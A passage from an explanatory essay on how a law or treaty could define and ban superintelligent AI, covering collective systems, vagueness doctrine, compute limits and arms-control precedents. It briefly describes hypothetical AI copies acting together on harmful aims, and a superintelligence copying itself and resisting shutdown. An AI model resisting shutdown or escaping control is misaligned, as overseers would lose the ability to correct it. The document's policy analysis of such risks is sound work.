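Such a collection might outperform every human across much of science and engineering, even though each part could do only one kind of work. A regulator who tested the programs separately would approve them all, as with the general model and its tools, but one who counted linked programs as a single system might find a superintelligence. Drexler would object that the combination lacks what makes a superintelligent agent dangerous, such as broad knowledge of the world and long-range goals of its own. But he admits that people could build a risky system from safe parts, so testing only the parts would not be enough.

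Drexler's plan would face a more basic problem under a ban. It assumes that AI can already improve itself rapidly and without a fixed limit, and it requires building a general, superintelligent learner before any specialist. Supporters of a ban want to prevent such AI from being built. Drexler offered the method as a stopgap in case it arrived before anyone knew how to control it. Under a ban, developers would have to train each specialist directly, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold.

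Aguirre supports a version of the idea that doesn't need this starting point. He would allow people to combine AI programs into a general, highly capable system if they can understand and strictly control it. A ban could similarly exempt systems in which a person reviews what the parts pass to one another. Human review would also remove most of the advantage of speed. If someone spends ten minutes checking each result, it makes little difference whether the AI produced it in a second or a minute.

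### Are firms, markets and the internet already superintelligent?

Organisations run national railways and build space shuttles, which no individual could do. A sceptic might therefore say that collective superintelligences are already common, and that a ban on them would either cover every large company or depend on an arbitrary exception. The sceptic might add that people have lived with companies for centuries without losing control of the world.

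Bostrom has excluded today's companies from superintelligence in two different ways. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify, he argues, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He allows that a set of networked computers could qualify. His 2014 book instead requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing group, which excludes today's companies by definition. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* takes a similar view, calling corporations superintelligent "only in a limited sense" because they excel at work that people can split into human-sized pieces.

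The 1998 answer is more useful to a legislator because the 2014 standard changes over time. Bostrom recognises this when he writes that modern humanity might look almost superintelligent by Stone Age standards. If a statute compared AI with the best organisations of the day, the threshold would rise as those organisations adopted AI, and a company could keep its system lawful by selling equally powerful ones to its rivals.

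A ban on *artificial* superintelligence can also exclude ordinary companies more simply, because people do most of a company's thinking. This difference matters for safety. Organisations react more slowly than their members. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a shop assistant can respond at once to someone stealing chewing gum, but a retail chain may take months or years to work out its procedures for theft. Employees can also refuse an order, resign or call the police. Thousands of copies of one AI could act much faster than a company, and if one copy was willing to do something terrible, the others probably would be too. The long history of companies is therefore weak evidence that large groups of AIs would be safe.

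The sceptic has a stronger point about mixed cases, such as a company with ten employees and 10,000 copies of an AI. It would make little sense to exempt the copies because ten people work alongside them, or to count all the people and computers as one AI. A regulator would have to assess what the copies could do with only the human help they normally get.

The internet raises a similar difficulty, because nearly every AI system is connected to it. If a connection were enough to make two programs one system, nearly all AI would be a single system with no identifiable owner. Aguirre's counting method has a milder version of this problem, because the count stops only where a person has made a significant contribution. Rival trading programs respond to each other's prices without human help, so on a literal reading each bank would have to include its competitors' computers in its own total.

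### How to draft the definition

A single general definition of superintelligence might look like Aguirre's, which covers AI that far surpasses people in all fields and outperforms their collective expertise, whether through generality, quality, speed or some other advantage. This includes every form in Bostrom's book, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether an AI's advantage came from quality or speed. But the definition doesn't specify how much speed is enough, or whether copies of an AI count together.

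Separate clauses for speed, numbers and quality would look more precise but would be easier to evade. Suppose one clause banned human-level AI that ran at 50 or more times human speed, and another banned running 10,000 or more copies of it. A company could run 9,000 copies at 40 times human speed and do

9,000 × 40 = 360,000 person-years of work a year

without breaking either rule. A limit on the product of speed and copies would close this gap, though only roughly, because the two aren't interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times as fast, but ten people searching in parallel are only a little faster than one. A separate clause on quality would bring back the problem of the Riemann hypothesis, and prosecutors would have to prove that no amount of human time could have produced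 the same result.

A better option is to keep one definition and add two rules for applying it. The first would set the time allowed for each task and the human standard to compare against. A law that defines superintelligence by its consequences could omit this rule. The second would count copies and other linked programs as one system if the same people control them and they exchange results while working on a common task. Under this rule, 10,000 cooperating copies run by one company would count as one system, while a chatbot's unrelated conversations and rival trading programs would be counted separately.

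The rule on copies would need protection against evasion, because a company could divide its copies among subsidiaries or pay another firm to run half of them. Competition law in Britain and the European Union treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, and a ban could do the same. It could also cover separate firms that knowingly run their copies as one team.

A company that goes from running one copy of an AI system to running 10,000 may not have developed anything, so a ban on development alone, such as the one the Statement calls for, might not apply to it. ControlAI's draft of the British bill also prohibits deploying or operating a superintelligence. Combined with a rule on linked copies, that prohibition could cover a company that reached superintelligence just by buying more chips.

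## Can a ban work if nobody can tell in advance what meets the definition?

The proposed bans forbid developing superintelligence but define it by what a finished system can do. A developer therefore has to decide whether a project is lawful before anyone can test the result, and no method reliably predicts a new model's abilities. A ban can still work if it forbids things a developer can check beforehand, such as training runs above a certain size or failing to filter dangerous material out of the data. But such rules also stop a lot of harmless work.

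### How well can experts predict a model's abilities?

In a podcast debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?*, Dean Ball described how his expectations about AI had changed. In spring 2024 Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic cyber and biological risks. He doubted that training the next models with ten times as much computation would give them dangerous skills in those fields, but said a model capable of deliberate reasoning might change his mind. Within months OpenAI released o1, which reasoned in this way and did far better at hacking, mathematics and biology. Ball may have been right about larger training runs, since o1's abilities came from a different training method and more computation at inference.

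Tegmark mentioned a study he co-wrote that put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. OpenAI released those models in March 2023 and August 2025, and a straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. Yet OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that Astra might already qualify as AGI. He was probably using a looser definition, so the 2029 forecast may still prove right, but a court could hardly use it to convict anyone.

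### Is "superintelligence" too vague for a law?

In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government how it planned to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Two months earlier, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she had said that the possibility "must be taken seriously" despite the uncertainty.

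Legislators can choose a definition while people still disagree about it, though they may choose a bad one. Governments have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism at the United Nations, but Britain has had one in statute since 2000. It is so broad that the Supreme Court expressed concern about it in 2013.

Ball imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science and AI research, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but he wondered how a statute could define superintelligence without covering it. He predicted that in practice legislators would simply allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7.

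This is a strong objection to the US summary of 3 September, which would plainly cover Ball's system. It is weaker against the British bill and the MIRI treaty, whose central definitions would not cover a system that was brilliant at mathematics but couldn't defeat an army. Both would still restrict the system's work on AI research.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Tegmark defended the Statement's lack of detail by arguing that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

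Age limits were hard to enforce at first. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, but many children had no reliable record of their age. Parliament therefore relied on a surgeon's certificate that the child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. This test could exclude small ten-year-olds who were allowed to work and admit tall eight-year-olds who weren't. The law worked better as records improved, but inspectors had understood what the age limit meant from the start.

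Mowshowitz reads the Statement as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. This reading is closer to a usable law because it covers what people do rather than what a system turns out to be, but someone still has to estimate the chance.

Tegmark also argued that a law needn't define superintelligence. A regulator could require companies to show that a powerful system won't help terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the government, much as a nuclear operator has to show that a meltdown can be expected less than once every 10,000 years. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said that aviation regulators check things like the materials in an aircraft's turbine blades, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash, and that nobody has comparable standards for general AI. He also feared that a regulator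 with such wide powers would block useful systems because they threatened jobs.

Under Tegmark's approach, the company bears the uncertainty, because a system that nobody understands doesn't get a licence. The law would still have to specify which systems need one. Tegmark suggested classes like those for medicines, with light rules for translation software and strict ones for the most powerful models. The boundaries between classes are definitions too, but a developer would usually face paperwork and delay, rather than 20 years in prison, if there was a mistake about them.

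Ball's deeper complaint was about the condition for lifting the ban. He thinks researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so only an officially approved group could do the research, which would give that group a dangerous monopoly. He told Scott Alexander that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

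### Is it too early to legislate?

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act before the necessary resources become small enough to hide. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, answered that this was like banning jet engines in 1920.

A law can define a banned system by what it can do, even if nobody knows how to build it. In 1920, before anyone had built a jet engine, legislators could have banned aircraft that flew faster than 500 miles an hour, though a law describing the engine's parts would probably have described the wrong ones. The comparison is a stronger argument against rules that assume a particular method than for definitions based on capability. Compute limits, for example, might miss a completely different kind of AI.

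Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said in a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 that LeCun also thinks superintelligence is a long way off and won't come from language models. Tarassenko placed general AI on the lowest of five levels, roughly equal to an unskilled person. That estimate looks much too low for the models of late 2026, although their success doesn't prove that language models can lead to superintelligence.

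In the same debate, Lord Hunt offered a precedent for acting early (Hansard, 2026). In the 1980s, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days. According to Hunt, scientists at the time could keep embryos alive for only two days. The rule became law in 1990, and researchers didn't come close to the limit until 2016, when they stopped their experiments at 13 days.

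The precedent shows that a limit can be useful long before anyone reaches it, and that limits are much easier to set with a good unit of measurement. Counting days works for laboratories because an embryo develops at a fairly predictable rate. Developers can count computing operations, but nobody knows how many it takes to produce a superintelligence.

Mowshowitz adds that opponents who think superintelligence is many years away should have little to fear from a ban, because it would affect almost nothing until then. That is true of the Statement read literally, but the more detailed proposals include rules on precursors that would affect developers immediately.

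### How precise does a criminal law have to be?

American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* traces this rule to the constitutional guarantee of due process. A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and it must not invite police and prosecutors to enforce it arbitrarily.

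In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with previous convictions for violent felonies. *Unconstitutional Vagueness*, an article on a later case, explains that this part counted any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine a typical example of the crime and guess how risky it was. The court said it did not doubt that laws could constitutionally apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

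The US bill falls between the two. A jury would consider a real system, which experts could test, but the jury would have to imagine that system trying to disempower humanity. The comparison clause that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September looks more vulnerable, because a developer can't tell from "a broad range of domains or tasks" how many tasks are too many.

Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law punishes only people who act knowingly. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring drivers carrying explosives to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". The court thought it fair that anyone who deliberately comes very close to forbidden conduct should risk crossing the line. Under this precedent, a laboratory that announces it is aiming for superintelligence and trains the most powerful model in the world would probably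 have a weak vagueness defense, while a university team adapting a small model would have a much stronger one.

Judges often require proof of knowledge even when a statute doesn't mention it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), prosecutors had to show that a man knew his rifle could fire automatically. If courts treated AI the same way, a prosecutor might have to show that a developer knew its model had the forbidden abilities. Few developers would know this before testing the finished model. The ban would then work mainly against people who kept or used a superintelligence after it was built, when it may be too late.

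British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention requires criminal offences to be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them liable. Broad standards can meet this requirement. In 2004, for example, the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that manslaughter by gross negligence, which can carry a life sentence, was too vague.

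*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that vague criminal laws are unjust because they require people to do the impossible. A developer who can't tell what a model will become can still comply with a ban on superintelligence by not training it, so the argument doesn't quite apply. But a cautious developer will also avoid many lawful projects. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes a warning from American free-speech law that vague rules make people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones would.

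### What does certainty cost?

The proposals give developers more certainty in several ways, and each of these forbids or discourages some harmless work.

| Method | Where it appears | What a developer knows before training | Harmless work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | British bill | Its own aim | Little, apart from boastful projects |
| Recklessness | British bill | A risk that experts dispute | Anything a cautious lawyer advises against |
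| Presumption | British bill, MIRI treaty | Whether it will exceed a compute limit, but not how much a skill will improve | Weak models that get better at a listed skill; large narrow models |
| Regulator's list | British bill | Which skills matter, but not whether the model will have them | Defensive security tools, trading software |
| Numerical limit | MIRI treaty, *A Narrow Path* | Whether it will cross the limit | Any model above the limit, whatever it does |

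Intent is the fairest test, since people usually know what they are trying to do. But a prosecutor would probably look for evidence of it in a company's publicity, and companies use the word "superintelligence" loosely. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company is "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Tegmark complained that Mark Zuckerberg had made superintelligence sound like it was about Meta's glasses. A law that relied on such statements might catch a company that only used the word to promote glasses, while serious developers would quickly learn to call their work something else.

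A recklessness standard covers developers who are more careful about what they say, but it requires a jury to judge risk, and estimates differ widely. In their debate, Ball put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90% if it remained unregulated. Ball later said that he had made his number up on the spot because he doesn't take such estimates seriously.

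A list of forbidden skills is easier to understand, but it doesn't help a developer who can't predict whether training will produce them. ControlAI's draft of the British bill partly solves this problem by requiring precautions that a developer can take before and during training. Ministers could also set test scores that count as evidence, though not conclusive, of a material improvement. A developer could then plan to test a model at intervals and stop if its scores got too close to those. However, developers of harmless models would have to take precautions too.

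Numerical limits give the most certainty. How much harmless work they forbid depends on how little experts know. Suppose experts think that training a superintelligence will take between 10^26 and 10^30 operations, and consider each power of ten in that range equally likely. The chance that a limit of L operations is too high to prevent one is

(log₁₀ L − 26) ÷ 4.

To keep this chance at 5%, the limit has to be 10^26.2, or about 1.6 × 10^26. If it later turns out that a superintelligence takes 10^28, the law will have banned training runs up to 63 times the limit that could not have produced one. If better research had narrowed the range to between 10^27.5 and 10^28.5, a limit with the same 5% risk would be about 3.5 × 10^27, and the largest harmless run it banned would be less than three times that size.

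These ranges are invented, and real experts can't agree on a range. But the calculation shows how better forecasting would let supporters of a ban be more confident that it worked and let developers do more without breaking it. A clear limit that bans too much isn't void for vagueness, so courts would probably leave this trade-off to legislators.

### Have arms treaties managed with broad terms?

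Supporters of a ban often point to weapons treaties. In the Lords debate, Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Separate schedules list particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. Chlorine isn't listed, because waterworks and factories need it, but an army that uses it as a weapon breaks the convention. The Novichok nerve agents weren't listed either when attackers used one in Salisbury in 2018. The convention already prohibited such an attack, and its members agreed to add the agents to the schedules the following year.

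ControlAI's bill has a similar structure, with a broad definition and lists that the home secretary can extend. The analogy holds well there, but the convention's broad rule depends on purpose. A company can say what its chlorine is for, and inspectors can check whether the amount makes sense. The drafters of bans on superintelligence think it would be dangerous whatever its makers wanted, so they can't distinguish lawful from unlawful systems by purpose. Superintelligence also can't be made in tiny amounts for testing, as a chemical can.

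Broad treaty language can also cause problems in criminal court. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car, front door and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn to her thumb. US federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year sentence. In 2014 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it didn't believe Congress had meant the law to cover such a local crime. A British court might likewise spare an engineer who improved a trading program, but Bond's conviction was overturned only after years of litigation.

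The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define "nuclear weapon" or "nuclear explosive device". This has caused little trouble, because physicists know what a nuclear explosion is. Governments have argued far more about what counts as manufacturing a weapon. In 1968 American officials told the Senate that building a prototype would break the treaty but enriching uranium for a peaceful programme would not. Iran later relied on the same distinction, and other governments spent years disputing its intentions.

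A ban on developing superintelligence would face the same argument about which early steps count, as well as an argument about what superintelligence is. Nuclear inspectors can at least track materials. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, a figure based on physics and experience. A limit on computation would serve a similar purpose, but nobody has built a superintelligence that could be used to work out the right limit.

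Lord Markham, an opposition spokesman in the debate, thought AI would also be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons. He said nuclear weapons take huge, visible facilities, and North Korea still got them. Miotti's reply to this kind of objection is that advanced AI has large facilities too. Its data centres use as much power as small cities, and almost all the best chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. He is probably right about the largest training runs today, but he accepts that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

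Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, supports a ban but points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon also differs from superintelligence in being "an instrument rather than an agent". It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. An inspector who finds an illegal warhead has time to decide what to do with it, but one who finds a superintelligence might not.

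### What 150 kilotons meant

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest precedent for a limit on computation, because it also set a numerical threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), but a hundredth of the yield of the largest American test.

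Like AI developers, nuclear weapon designers couldn't predict exactly what their work would produce. A U.S. State Department document records an understanding that this uncertainty might lead to "slight unintended breaches". *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* puts the number of breaches allowed at one or two a year.

Checking what the other side had done was harder. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from shock waves recorded by distant instruments, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violations. Many seismologists thought the estimates were too high because analysts relied on measurements from Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the shock. The Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure yields.

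Computation is easier to predict than a bomb's yield because the developer chooses how much to use. But yield directly measures a bomb's power, while computation is only a rough guide to what an AI can do. Better algorithms also change how much an AI can do with the same amount of computation.

The British draft also allows for accidents. It would require the home secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop developers from reporting unintended results. Developers would have to show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme is sensible because the developer will often be the first to discover that a model falls under the ban.

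Such an allowance is safe only if a small breach does little harm. A test of 160 kilotons is not much worse than one of 150, but a model slightly beyond the point at which people can control it could be a catastrophe, and nobody knows where that point is. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit below the size of models already in use, hoping that a developer who exceeded it by accident would still be a long way from superintelligence.
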